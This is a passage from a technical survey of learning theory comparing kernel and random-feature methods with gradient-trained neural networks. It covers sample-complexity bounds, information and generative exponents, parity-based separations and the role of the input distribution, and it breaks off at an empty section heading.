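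With d = 1,000 and a million samples, a kernel can fit at most 0.6% of a degree-3 target. If the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs does not change its value, then rotating the target has the same effect as rotating the sample. All rotations of the sample are equally likely, so for such a kernel the bound holds for each individual target, on average over samples.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a sharper result for large d. If m lies between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, and is not too close to either, the error of any rotation-invariant kernel method is at least the mean square of the target's parts above degree l. Kernel ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the norm, achieves this bound for suitable kernels.

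The table applies this to two targets with d = 1,000. Each percentage is the share of the target's variance left after a kernel fits all parts up to the given degree, computed in the limit of large d.

| Highest degree fitted | Independent functions of that degree | Left over for a ReLU neuron | Left over for z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 500,499 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 167,166,000 | 3.3% | 0% |
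| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4% | 0% |

Gradient descent on a single neuron needs far fewer samples. Under technical conditions on σ, it reaches an error of order (d log d)/m once m exceeds a constant times d log d. For d = 1,000, d log d is about 6,900. The neuron has the same activation function as the target, so gradient descent only has to find u. For σ(z) = z³ − 3z and the same d, a kernel would need over a hundred million samples to improve on a constant prediction. For a ReLU neuron, the kernel's error also stays above a positive constant, but that constant is small.

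The lower bound covers every kernel that depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩, with any loss function. On the sphere, this includes kernels based on distance, such as the Gaussian kernel, and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights. It doesn't cover a kernel that favours certain directions, which may need few samples for targets along them. Such a kernel still fails along most other directions, because the averaging over rotated targets uses no property of the kernel.

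Finite width imposes a similar limit even with unlimited data. When the number of hidden units N is between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, training only the output weights fits the parts of the target up to degree l. Using the tangent features of the hidden weights raises this to degree l + 1, but takes Nd parameters instead of N, so the two methods are equally good for a given number of parameters. In experiments with up to 100 dimensions, training only the output weights of random hidden units did no better than a constant prediction on the quadratic target that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the rest.

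### A single neuron and random features

Yehudai and Shamir obtained an exponential bound for a similar problem. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is the ReLU neuron max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩ + b*), where w* has length d³ and b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in absolute value. The predictor is a weighted sum of r random features whose norms may themselves be exponentially large. If its squared error is at most 1/50, then

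r · max |aᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴),

where the aᵢ are the weights on the features and c is a positive constant. So either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in d. They conjecture that the restriction on the weights is unnecessary.

The proof builds on Shamir's result about periodic targets. A sum of about 6d² ReLU units plus a constant gives a wave ψ. For a vector w of length d in a random direction, any fixed function has an exponentially small average squared correlation with ψ(⟨w, x⟩), so a combination of the features with moderate weights cannot approximate the wave. If the features could approximate every ReLU unit in the sum, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one unit.

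For any distribution of features, including kernel features, this argument produces one w* for which the bound holds. If the features first apply a random linear map with rows drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the bound holds for every w* of length d³, because rotating the inputs turns one such w* into another. Standard network initializations have this symmetry.

The bound looks much stronger than a power of d, but it requires much greater accuracy. The target's values can be of order d³, so a squared error of 1/50 may be a tiny fraction of their mean square. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, the target has a fixed scale and the error is a constant. Neither result implies the other. Yehudai and Shamir also note that existing proofs that gradient methods learn a single ReLU neuron usually leave out the bias b*, though they don't expect including it to cause difficulty.

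Their paper also contains a positive result that holds for every distribution on inputs of length at most 1. If the activation function has suitable Taylor coefficients, SGD on a wide enough network does nearly as well as the best polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients. The proof treats the network as a set of random features and requires a width that grows like d^(12k²) for degree k, or d⁴⁸ for quadratic polynomials.

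### From the information exponent to the generative exponent

The number of samples that SGD needs for a single-index target again depends on the information exponent k, the lowest Hermite degree in the target. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for |z| and z², and 3 for z³ − 3z, which is itself a Hermite polynomial. For a neuron with weight vector w of length 1 and Gaussian inputs, normalized Hermite polynomials satisfy

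E( hⱼ(⟨w, x⟩) · h_k(⟨u, x⟩) ) = ⟨w, u⟩ᵏ if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the number of samples follows from this. At a random start, ⟨w, u⟩ is about 1/√d. The part of the expected gradient that points towards u is of order ⟨w, u⟩ᵏ⁻¹, or d^(−(k−1)/2). The gradient from one example has length about √d and is nearly all noise. Averaging over m examples reduces the noise to √(d/m), so the cosine between the averaged gradient and u is about √m · d^(−k/2). This exceeds 1/√d, the typical cosine between a random vector and u, only if m is at least about dᵏ⁻¹.

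Other algorithms can need far fewer samples because they transform the labels first. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so the label has no correlation with any single coordinate. But the average of y³z is

945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Cubing the labels thus turns a target with information exponent 3 into one with exponent 1. The generative exponent s, which Damian and coauthors introduced in 2024, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives its value for non-constant polynomials as 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise.

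A correlational query uses the label only as a factor, so it cannot include the label's cube. Correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries when the labels are ±1 and D is known, but with real-valued labels they are weaker even when D is known.

For some targets, no transformation of the label helps. One is y = z² · exp(−z²), which has information exponent 4, as we saw earlier. Each label strictly between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of z², one below 1 and the other above. Given the label, the probability of each value is proportional to 1/|z² − 1|, so the average of z² − 1 is zero for every label. No function of the label therefore correlates with the Hermite polynomial of degree 2. Correlations with the odd-degree polynomials vanish by symmetry, so the generative exponent is also 4. Such cancellation is unusual, and *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large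 Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes targets with s > 2 as "extremely fine-tuned".

The next table compares the methods for d = 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The query rows convert a tolerance of τ to 1/τ² samples, as is usual.

| Method | Samples | z³ − 3z | z² · exp(−z²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d^q to fit the part of degree q | 10⁹ | 10¹² to improve on a constant |
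| SGD using each example once | dᵏ⁻¹ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Correlational queries | d^(k/2) | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| General statistical queries | d or d^(s/2), whichever is larger | 10³ | 10⁶ |

### Reusing examples and changing the loss

Gradient descent can transform labels without anyone programming it to do so. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one neuron that starts at zero and takes two steps on the same example (x, y). If we keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label, the weights become

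w = ησ′(0) · y · x + η · y · σ′( ησ′(0) · ‖x‖² · y ) · x.

The first term is an ordinary correlational query. In the second, the label also passes through σ′. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size η of order 1/d makes this nonlinear effect substantial. For example, if σ′ has a quadratic term, the update contains a multiple of y³x, whose average is 324u for the target z³ − 3z.

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained this way, one layer after the other, learns any single-index polynomial from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever its information exponent. This disproved a conjecture that SGD on a fixed training set needs at least d^(k/2) samples. In experiments on z³ − 3z, a network of 1,024 ReLU units reached a low error with roughly d samples when it reused the same batch. With fresh examples at every step, it failed to find the hidden direction even with on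 the order of d² samples.

For targets with higher generative exponents, Chen and colleagues gave a gradient method for two-layer networks that matches the query bound in the last row of the table for every s. The method averages gradients over many randomly perturbed copies of the weights to reduce noise. For the target z² · exp(−z²), in dimensions from 37 to 122, the number of samples it needed grew roughly as d², as predicted. The designer has to know s to choose the activation function.

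The choice of loss function can also transform labels. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, defined queries that return the derivative of a given loss for any differentiable model. They applied them to targets that depend on a few unknown coordinates, with inputs from a known product distribution. One example uses uniform bits and four unknown relevant ones:

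y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The label has no correlation with any single bit, so for the model 3 + ωxᵢ at ω = 0, the derivative of the squared loss, 2(3 − y)xᵢ, averages to zero for every bit. The derivative of the absolute loss |3 + ωxᵢ − y| is xᵢ times the sign of 3 − y. The label exceeds 3 only when all four relevant bits are +1, which happens once in 16 inputs, so this derivative averages −1/8 for a relevant bit and 0 for any other. Testing all the bits this way takes about d queries, whereas the task takes about d³ with the squared loss.

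Joshi and colleagues show that, for these targets, the squared loss gives exactly the power of correlational queries and the absolute loss gives the power of all statistical queries. Lower bounds for correlational queries therefore have little bearing on training with other losses when the labels are real numbers.

### Several hidden directions

A multi-index model is a target that depends on x only through its projections z₁, …, z_r onto r hidden directions, where r stays fixed as d grows. A learner can find these directions in stages, treating the coordinates already found as part of the label. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, assign each stage its own generative exponent and call the largest one, s, the generative leap. They prove that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data need about d^(s/2) samples, or d if that is larger. Their spectral algorithm,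 which uses the leading eigenvectors of matrices computed from the data, succeeds with about this many samples without knowing how the label depends on the projections.

For all polynomials and many ReLU networks, s is at most 2, so about d samples are enough. But the sign of z₁z₂…z_r takes only two values, so transforming it doesn't help. The lowest-degree polynomial that correlates with it is the product z₁z₂…z_r, so s = r. For r = 4 and d = 1,000, the bound is on the order of a million samples.

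Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn many polynomial multi-index targets from about d samples in about d² time. Their bounds leave out factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Earlier results for general classes of such targets had needed about d² samples. While the first-layer weights are small, each neuron evolves as if gradient descent were repeatedly multiplying its weight vector by a sample estimate of the matrix

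E( ℓ′(0, y) · xxᵀ ),

where ℓ′(0, y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, at prediction 0. Repeated multiplication amplifies the hidden directions relative to the noise. Training must last more than a constant number of steps to suppress the noise, but must stop before every neuron lines up with the single strongest direction.

The theorem requires this matrix to have rank r, so that every hidden direction appears in it. This excludes targets whose directions only become visible in stages. It also excludes z³ − 3z under the squared, absolute and Huber losses, because for these losses ℓ′(0, y) is an odd function of y, and so of z, which makes the matrix zero. Zhang and colleagues expect some common loss to work for most targets, but the guarantee holds only for a loss that does.

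Plain SGD that uses each example only once can need many more samples. Barzilai and Shamir prove that SGD with the correlation loss takes about d^(p−1) steps when the target is a product of p ≥ 2 smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different hidden coordinate. Their bound also covers deep networks if the gradient condition number stays bounded and the first layer is much narrower than d.

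All of these exponents are for a fixed number of hidden directions. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) shows that if the number grows as any fixed power of d, the exponent for statistical queries can be arbitrarily large, even when the target is a sum of polynomials that each depend on a single projection of the input.

### Where the proofs use the input distribution

The kernel bound depends on the inputs filling all d dimensions evenly. Suppose they lie on a sphere in a 10-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space. A rotation-invariant kernel on the whole space is also rotation-invariant on the subspace, so the relevant count for degree 3 is B(10, 3) = 210 instead of 167,166,000. A few thousand samples may then be enough for the kernel, and most of its disadvantage disappears. Ghorbani and colleagues hoped for a similar improvement with random features when the inputs are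 only close to such a subspace, but they had not proved it.

The information exponent depends on the mean and variance of the inputs. If the inputs have mean μ along u, then z = g + μ with g a standard Gaussian, and

z³ − 3z = (g³ − 3g) + 3μ(g² − 1) + 3μ²g + μ³.

With μ = 0.5, a linear term 0.75g appears, so the information exponent drops from 3 to 1. A change in variance also creates a linear term. Similarly, when the inputs to a parity of a few bits are biased, single bits begin to correlate with the label. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the exponent also loses its meaning if the learner chooses its own inputs.

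Zhang and colleagues use Gaussian inputs to show that their matrix contains only the hidden directions. When Gaussian inputs have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the projections z₁, …, z_r are independent of the input's component perpendicular to the hidden directions, so that component averages out. If the coordinates are correlated, an irrelevant coordinate correlated with z₁ also appears in the matrix, and gradient descent may amplify it along with the hidden directions. Damian and colleagues likewise leave open the case where the inputs have different variances in different directions.

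Barzilai and Shamir's random-walk argument works for inputs with mean zero whose projections rarely take large values and whose lengths are nearly constant, including uniform inputs on the cube or the sphere. They assume Gaussian inputs only to calculate how small the average gradient is for a particular target.

The lower bounds for kernels carry over to distribution-free learning, but the guarantees for networks do not, because the proof that gradient descent finds u covers only Gaussian inputs.

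## 2019–2021: Networks against kernels on Boolean inputs, and who may see the distribution

For Boolean inputs, the lower bound for kernels follows from counting dimensions and does not require symmetry. It holds for every feature map, including one tailored to the input distribution. But only some of the separations that researchers proved between 2019 and 2021 hold even when the designer of the feature map knows the distribution. In the others, that knowledge would make the problem trivial.

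### p features against N targets

Fix an input distribution D and let h₁, …, h_N be targets with values ±1 that are uncorrelated under D. The designer chooses p features. All linear predictors over them lie in a space of functions with dimension at most p, so at most p orthonormal functions v₁, v₂, … span that space. The best predictor for hᵢ is its projection onto the space. Since hᵢ has mean square 1, the squared error of the projection is

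1 − Σⱼ ( E(hᵢvⱼ) )².

Now add up over the targets. For each j, the squared correlations of vⱼ with all N targets sum to at most E(vⱼ²) = 1, by the same inequality that limited statistical queries for parities. The double sum is therefore at most p, and the average squared error over the targets is at least

1 − p/N.

Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. When the targets are the 1,048,576 parities on 20 uniform bits, the average error with 100,000 features is at least 0.90, and reducing it to 0.1 requires at least 943,718 features.

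Drawing the features at random does not help, because the bound holds for every map and so for any average over maps. Infinitely many features do not help a kernel either. As in the Gaussian case, m examples confine its predictor to m dimensions, so m replaces p in the bound. This step relies on a fixed distribution D, because the m dimensions depend on the sampled inputs, and under a fixed D those inputs carry no information about the target. If each target had its own distribution, the inputs could reveal the target.

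Kamath and colleagues extended the bound to targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the targets' correlation matrix. The average squared error is at least λ(1 − p/N), and λ is at least 1/2 if no correlation between distinct targets exceeds 1/(2N) in absolute value. They used this version to prove Yehudai and Shamir's conjecture that approximating a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs requires a number of random features exponential in the dimension, however large the weights on those features are.

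### Approximate dimension and margin

Exact dimension complexity allows no mistake on any input, whereas a learner can usually afford a few. Kamath and colleagues therefore defined versions that allow a small error ε and a random feature map. Let P be a probability distribution over maps φ with p features, and consider the condition

E_φ( min over w of err(⟨w, φ⟩; D, h) ) ≤ ε.

The approximate dimension complexity under a named distribution D, written dc_ε^D(H), is the smallest p for which some P satisfies this condition for every h in H. The distribution-free version, dc_ε(H), is the smallest p for which a single P satisfies it for every h and every D. The weights w may depend on D in both definitions, because the learner fits them to data, but P may depend on D only in the first. The margin versions are analogous, but limit the length of w instead of the number of features.

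The new quantities are closer than the exact ones to the number of examples that linear methods need. On the order of dc_(ε/2)(H)/ε² examples are enough for a linear learner under every distribution. Under any D, every linear or kernel method needs at least dc_ε^D(H) examples to reach error ε, even if it penalizes the norm of w. Kamath and colleagues could not prove this lower bound with dc_ε(H) in place of dc_ε^D(H), because their proof builds a map from the inputs in a sample, and that map depends on D.

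Allowing some error also reduces the number of features needed to represent a class that has a large margin. The exact argument had to preserve the label for every pair of a function and an input, which brought in the factor ln(MN). If each label may change with probability η, 8 ln(4/η)/γ² random directions are enough, and this number does not grow with the size of the class or of the input space. For a margin of 0.1 and η = 0.01, it is about 4,800 features, compared with 23,300 for the exact version with 2²⁰ functions on 20 bits.

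For some classes the approximate dimension is exponentially smaller than the exact one, even when a single random map must work for every distribution. In one example, the input x = (x₁, …, x_k) consists of k blocks of b bits, and each target has a string (h₁, …, h_k) divided the same way. The label is −1 if the last block on which the two strings agree is odd-numbered, and +1 otherwise. A linear rule can compute this label from the k tests "xᵢ = hᵢ" by giving test i the weight (−1)ⁱ2ⁱ, so that the last match outweighs all earlier ones, and adding a constant of 1, which makes the label +1 when no blocks match.

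An exact test uses a feature for each of the 2ᵇ possible values of a block. A cheaper test replaces the block with r random parities of its bits and uses a feature for each of their 2ʳ possible values. Two different blocks produce the same parities with probability 2⁻ʳ. If 2ʳ is at least k/ε, the chance of a false match anywhere in a given input is at most ε, so at most 2k²/ε + 1 features are enough under any distribution. For blocks of about k^(1/3) bits, however, Chattopadhyay and Mande had proved that an exact map needs 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) features, where n = kb. (Kamath and colleagues derived this gap from a general theorem about threshold circuits, which gives a bound of order n⁴/ε for the approximate dimension.)

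So a large exact dimension complexity does not prove that fixed features are useless for learning. A small random feature map may still be enough to learn the class to any constant accuracy under every distribution. The gap between the exact and approximate feature counts can be even wider when the designer knows D. Some classes of VC dimension 2 on n bits need 2^(Ω(n)) features for exact representation, but about 1/ε² features, taken from the list in Haussler's lemma, are enough for approximation. Kamath and colleagues left open whether a small VC dimension also bounds the distribution-free quantity dc_ε(H).

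### Squared error and wrong labels

The bound 1 − p/N applies to the squared error. It constrains the number of wrong labels less, because a predictor can have the right sign on every input but vary so much in magnitude that no rescaling brings its squared error near zero.

Kamath and colleagues proved a weaker bound when error is measured as the fraction of wrong labels. Suppose the input is n uniform bits and the target is one of them, unknown to the learner. To get at least 90% of the labels right, a linear method needs about 0.02n features, up to lower-order terms. For a million bits, that is about 21,000 features and at least as many examples. A learner that looks for the matching bit needs on the order of log n examples. The gap is exponential in the VC dimension, but the linear method needs no more than n examples.

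A much stronger bound of this kind would settle an old problem about circuits. Suppose some explicit class of functions on n-bit inputs, each describable in n bits, needed more than polynomially many features at a constant error rate. Then circuits with two layers of threshold gates would need more than polynomially many gates to compute h(x) from x and the description of a function h in the class. In 2020 the best known lower bound for an explicit function was only about n^1.5 gates. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is why work on networks and kernels had concentrated on squared error.

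### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

A network trained with approximate gradients cannot learn long parities from uniform inputs, so a separation based on parities requires other inputs. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), Daniely and Malach used an input distribution that depends on the target parity. Let A be the set of k relevant bits, with k odd. With probability 1/2, all n bits are uniform. Otherwise, the bits outside A are uniform and the bits in A are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The label is the parity of the bits in A, and D_A denotes the resulting distribution.

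When the bits in A are all equal, their parity is their common value, because k is odd. The label therefore has correlation 1/2 with every bit in A and correlation 0 with every other bit. For n = 1,000, about 370 examples are enough to tell the bits in A from the others with 99% confidence.

The first gradient step of a two-layer network finds the same pattern. The starting output is zero, so the gradient of the hinge loss, max(1 − y·g(x), 0) for a prediction g(x), is just a correlation with the label. For an incoming weight wⱼ of a hidden unit, it is proportional to

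E( y · xⱼ · σ′(⟨w, x⟩ + b) ),

where σ′ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the unit is in its active range. Consider a unit whose random starting weights on A add up to zero, and which therefore doesn't react when the bits in A are all equal. In that half of the data, yxⱼ is always 1 for j in A, so the average is large. For j outside A it is zero, because y is independent of everything else in the expression. The uniform half contributes almost nothing in either case, since a fixed function of the input has a tiny correlation with most parities.

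Daniely and Malach set the step size and the weight penalty so that the first step also erases the starting weights. After that step, a usable unit has nearly equal weights on the k relevant bits and almost none elsewhere, so its output is a function of the sum of those bits. At least one unit in about 14√k is usable. The parity depends only on the same sum, which takes k + 1 values, so a weighted combination of enough usable units reproduces it. The first layer hardly changes in the remaining steps, and fitting the output weights is a convex problem.

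The theorem assumes exact average gradients. The network's size and the number of training steps are polynomial in k and 1/ε, but n must be at least of order k³⁴/ε⁴. For k = 7, the factor k³⁴ alone is about 5 × 10²⁸, so the result describes growth rates rather than networks of realistic size.

Linear methods fail on the uniform half of the data. Take N features with values between −1 and 1, and a weight vector w of length at most B. The hinge loss is never below 1 − y·g(x), so on uniform inputs its average is at least

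1 − ⟨w, c_A⟩ ≥ 1 − B‖c_A‖,

where c_A lists the correlations of the features with the parity χ_A. For each feature, the squares of its correlations with all parities sum to at most 1. If k ≤ n/16, there are at least 16ᵏ sets A of size k, so the average of ‖c_A‖² over these sets is at most N/16ᵏ. For some A, then, the loss on the whole distribution is at least

1/2 − B√N/(2 · 4ᵏ).

Either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in k to get the loss much below 1/2. (Daniely and Malach's own proof is longer and has 2ᵏ in place of 4ᵏ.) A loss of 1/2 is easy to reach with the predictor xᵢ, for any bit i in A. Its hinge loss is 0 when the relevant bits are all equal and averages 1 on the uniform half, and it labels three inputs in four correctly.

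The inputs alone also reveal A, because two bits in A agree with probability 3/4 and any other pair agrees with probability 1/2. A designer who saw unlabelled data from D_A could find A and use χ_A as the only feature, and the linear method would then be perfect. So the separation holds only if the designer chooses the features before seeing D_A.

### When the tangent kernel must have an advantage

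Daniely and Malach's linear predictors do much better than guessing, as do the kernels in the other separations of the time. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether kernels must have this advantage in every such separation. Gradient descent might only amplify an advantage that the tangent kernel already has at the start of training, much as boosting amplifies a weak learner.

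The loss is half the squared error, so predicting 0 has loss 1/2 on ±1 labels, and an edge is any improvement on 1/2. Each gradient may be off by a vector of length up to τ, and training has to succeed whatever these errors are. If C bounds the network's output and the length of its gradient with respect to the weights, about C²/τ² examples are enough to estimate each gradient to within τ.

Suppose the network's output is zero on every input at the start, which Malach and colleagues call an unbiased initialization. If gradient descent gets below loss 1/2, the tangent kernel at the starting weights has an edge of at least τ²/(2C²). The proof is short. If the first gradient were shorter than τ, the estimate could be zero at every step and training would never move. So its length is at least τ. The tangent model has the same gradient at the start, and moving its weights a distance a against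 the gradient lowers its loss by at least

aτ − a²C²/2,

which equals τ²/(2C²) at a = τ/C². With C/τ = 100, corresponding to about 10,000 examples, the guaranteed edge is 0.00005.

This has a strong consequence for distribution-free learning. With a zero output at the start, the first gradient is −E( h(x)∇f(x) ), where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the p weights. If gradient descent beats the zero prediction for h under every D, then for every D some w of length 1 satisfies E( h(x)⟨w, ∇f(x)⟩ ) ≥ τ. By the minimax theorem, as in the argument about correlational queries, a single w of length at most 1 satisfies

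h(x) · ⟨w, ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ τ for every x.

The p derivatives at the starting weights therefore form a fixed feature map for the whole class, so dc(H) ≤ p and mc(H) ≤ C/τ. If the starting weights are random, the same reasoning still bounds the margin complexity. To learn a class with large dimension complexity under every distribution, a network trained with approximate gradients of this kind must start with an output that is not zero.

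The kernel's edge can be tiny while the network's loss is zero. Malach and colleagues consider parities of k bits under a fixed input distribution, which is uniform with probability 1 − α and otherwise has independent bits with mean 1/2. The label then has correlation α · 2^(1−k) with each relevant bit and a quarter of that with each of the others. Their network behaves like the linear function 2⟨θ, x⟩ near θ = 0, but once any weight reaches 3/n, it outputs the parity of all bits whose weight is at least 3/n. With a suitable step size, the first step puts the relevant weights at 4/n and the others at 1/n, each with an error of at most 1/n, so the network then outputs the correct parity.

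A kernel has no such second stage. By the dimension count on the uniform part, any p features leave some target with a loss of at least

1/2 − α/2 − p/(2N),

where N is the number of sets of k bits. If k is about log₂ n and α is one over a polynomial, the edge of every polynomial-size kernel is at most about α/2, even though its designer knows D. In the smallest case, n = k = 2, the target is the XOR of two bits, and the tangent kernel's edge is again at most α/2.

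The network is artificial, with about log n layers, mostly fixed weights and a single large step. In an experiment, Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on 128 bits, with k = 7, and it learned the parity when α was positive. A kernel with about 17,000 features, as many as this network has weights, could improve on α/2 by only 10⁻⁷, because there are about 9.5 × 10¹⁰ sets of 7 bits. At α = 0 the inputs are uniform and the network has no signal to learn from either, so this separation does not extend to every distribution.

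### A start with nonzero output

If the network's initial output is not zero, the tangent kernel may have no edge. Malach and colleagues show this with "leaky parities", where the relevant set I can be any set of two or more bits. With probability 1 − α, the input is uniform and the label is the parity χ_I(x). With probability α, the input is the string with +1 at the positions in I and −1 elsewhere, and the label is a fair coin flip. Bit i therefore has mean α if i is in I and −α otherwise, and it has zero correlation with the label.

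The network for this problem initially outputs −1 on every input. The labels average zero, so the errors have a nonzero average, and the first gradient therefore depends on the average of each bit even though no bit correlates with the label. An added constant makes the step four times as large for relevant weights as for the rest. The network then switches to outputting the parity of the bits with large weights. Its loss is at most α, which comes from the coin-flip labels.

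No kernel chosen in advance can use the leak. On the uniform part, the target may be any of 2ⁿ − n − 1 uncorrelated parities, and on the leaked string the labels are random, so for some I a kernel with p features has an edge of at most p/(2(2ⁿ − n − 1)). For n = 60 and a billion features, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Therefore no polynomial-size network with zero initial output can learn leaky parities from approximate gradients of polynomial accuracy, because its tangent kernel would need an inverse-polynomial edge, which the bound rules out.

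A designer who knows the input distribution can again choose a kernel with an edge. For the squared loss, Malach and colleagues consider the path that gradient descent would take if every label were 0, which depends on the inputs but not on the target. If the tangent kernels along this path had almost no edge, the labels would change each gradient by less than the permitted error. Training could then follow the same path for every target and end with a function that does not depend on the labels. So if training succeeds, the average of the tangent kernels along the path has an edge of at least one over a polynomial. For leaky parities the path depends on I, so no single kernel works for all of them.

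*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general result consistent with this. Under a given input distribution, an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a class if and only if some kernel class approximates every target slightly better than a trivial prediction does. Such a kernel approximation implies only weak learning, as the earlier "x₁ or parity" class shows.

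### What "distribution independent" refers to

Both kinds of example are separations, but they differ in whether the kernel may depend on the input distribution. Malach and colleagues call learning distribution dependent if the input distribution is fixed, or if the kernel may depend on it, as when a designer builds the kernel from unlabelled data. They call learning distribution independent if one kernel or network must work for a family of learning problems whose input distributions may differ.

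In this terminology, a distribution-dependent separation is the stronger one. The biased parities are hard for every small kernel under a single distribution D, even if the designer knows D. The leaky parities and Daniely and Malach's parities are hard only for kernels chosen without knowledge of D, because a designer who knew D could identify the relevant set from it and add the right parity as a feature.

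Here "distribution independent" describes what the kernel's designer may know, not the range of inputs on which the network succeeds. The leaky-parity network must handle 2ⁿ − n − 1 input distributions, but each was built to reveal the relevant bits. The network has no guarantee for parities under uniform inputs, where the average of every bit is zero. Malach and colleagues write that in all the settings they survey, the guarantees for gradient descent are "under severe restrictions on the input distribution". Neither family therefore gives a distribution-free separation.

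### A network guarantee for any inputs

One earlier paper in their survey did claim a distribution-free result. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied a three-layer residual network, in which a shortcut carries the output of the first hidden layer past the second. Its targets have the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F and G are smooth two-layer networks and α is small. SGD brings the network's squared error down to order α⁴, for any distribution of suitably scaled inputs. The number of samples depends on the complexity of F, and not on the much greater complexity of the composition G(F(x)).

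The first layer learns F, but only to within about α, because it cannot represent the rest of the target. The second layer applies G to this approximation. Since G's contribution is multiplied by α, an error of size α in its input produces an error of about α² in the output, or α⁴ when squared. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the layers have to train at the same time, because the second layer could not correct the first layer's error if the first were already frozen.

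For the kernel lower bound, the inputs are strings of d bits, and the bits that matter are uniform. F picks out k unknown bits and G multiplies them, so the target's outputs are

x_(i₁) + αx_(i₁)⋯x_(i_k), …, x_(i_k) + αx_(i₁)⋯x_(i_k).

A kernel can easily learn the individual bits. Their product is one of about dᵏ/k! uncorrelated functions, so by the dimension count a kernel needs on the order of dᵏ samples to learn it. With far fewer samples, the kernel's squared error stays above α² for at least 99% of the targets, while the network's error reaches nearly α⁴ with about d/α⁸ samples. For α = 0.1, d = 100,000 and k = 3, the kernel needs around 10¹⁵ samples and the network around 10¹³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

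The lower bound can assume uniform bits because one bad distribution is enough to prove it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that some such choice is unavoidable, since both the network and kernel methods would learn from a constant number of samples if only a few coordinates of the input were ever nonzero. The result therefore has the form of a distribution-free separation, in which the network succeeds on every distribution and kernels fail on at least one.

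The gap is much narrower than the one in the 2026 open problem. For constant k, a designer can take all products of up to k bits as features, on the order of dᵏ in total, and a linear predictor over them fits every target exactly under every distribution. The corresponding kernel therefore also learns the class in polynomial time, with a larger exponent, as Daniely and Malach had noted. A companion theorem for general feature maps also has a polynomial gap and rules out maps whose number of features is the square of the network's training time. On a fixed class, the network's error stops at order α⁴ rather than going to zero, and a smaller error requires a class with a smaller α. The result shows that a network can be more accurate than any kernel given the same number of samples, but not that it can learn a class for which no small feature map exists.

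The table sorts the separations by the order of choices in the kernel bound. The last column gives the inputs for which the network has a guarantee. Malach and colleagues do not count Yehudai and Shamir's result as a full separation, because the network's guarantee omits the bias term.

| Order of choices in the kernel bound | Work and targets | Which kernels fail, and by how much | Inputs covered by the network's guarantee |
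|---|---|---|---|
| One D and one target, then a kernel of a particular type | Ghorbani and colleagues: a single neuron | Rotation-invariant kernels with polynomially many samples keep a constant error | Gaussian |
| One D and one target, then a kernel of a particular type | Malach and colleagues: XOR of two bits | The tangent kernel at the start has an edge of at most α/2 | The one named mixture |
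| One D, then any small map, then a target | Yehudai and Shamir, strengthened by Kamath and colleagues: a ReLU neuron with a bias term | Maps with fewer than exponentially many features keep a positive error | Gaussian, without the bias term |
| One D, then any small map, then a target | Allen-Zhu and Li: k bits plus α times their product | Squared error stays above α² with far fewer than dᵏ samples | Every D, up to an error of order α⁴ |
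| One D, then any small map, then a target | Malach and colleagues: parities of log₂ n partly biased bits | Edge of at most about α/2 | The one named mixture |
| Any small map, then a target with its own D | Daniely and Malach: parities of k bits | Hinge loss stays near 1/2, if the weights are also bounded | The distributions D_A |
| Any small map, then a target with its own D | Malach and colleagues: leaky parities | Exponentially small edge | The leaky distributions |

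## 2025 to summer 2026: Does the advantage of networks need a chosen distribution?

By 2025, every known superpolynomial separation between networks and fixed features relied on input distributions that made the targets easy for the network, such as Gaussian vectors or biased bits. A class that separates the two under every distribution might exist but not yet have been found. It was also possible that no such class exists, and that a modest number of fixed features is enough to learn anything a network can learn under every distribution.

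### The case that it does

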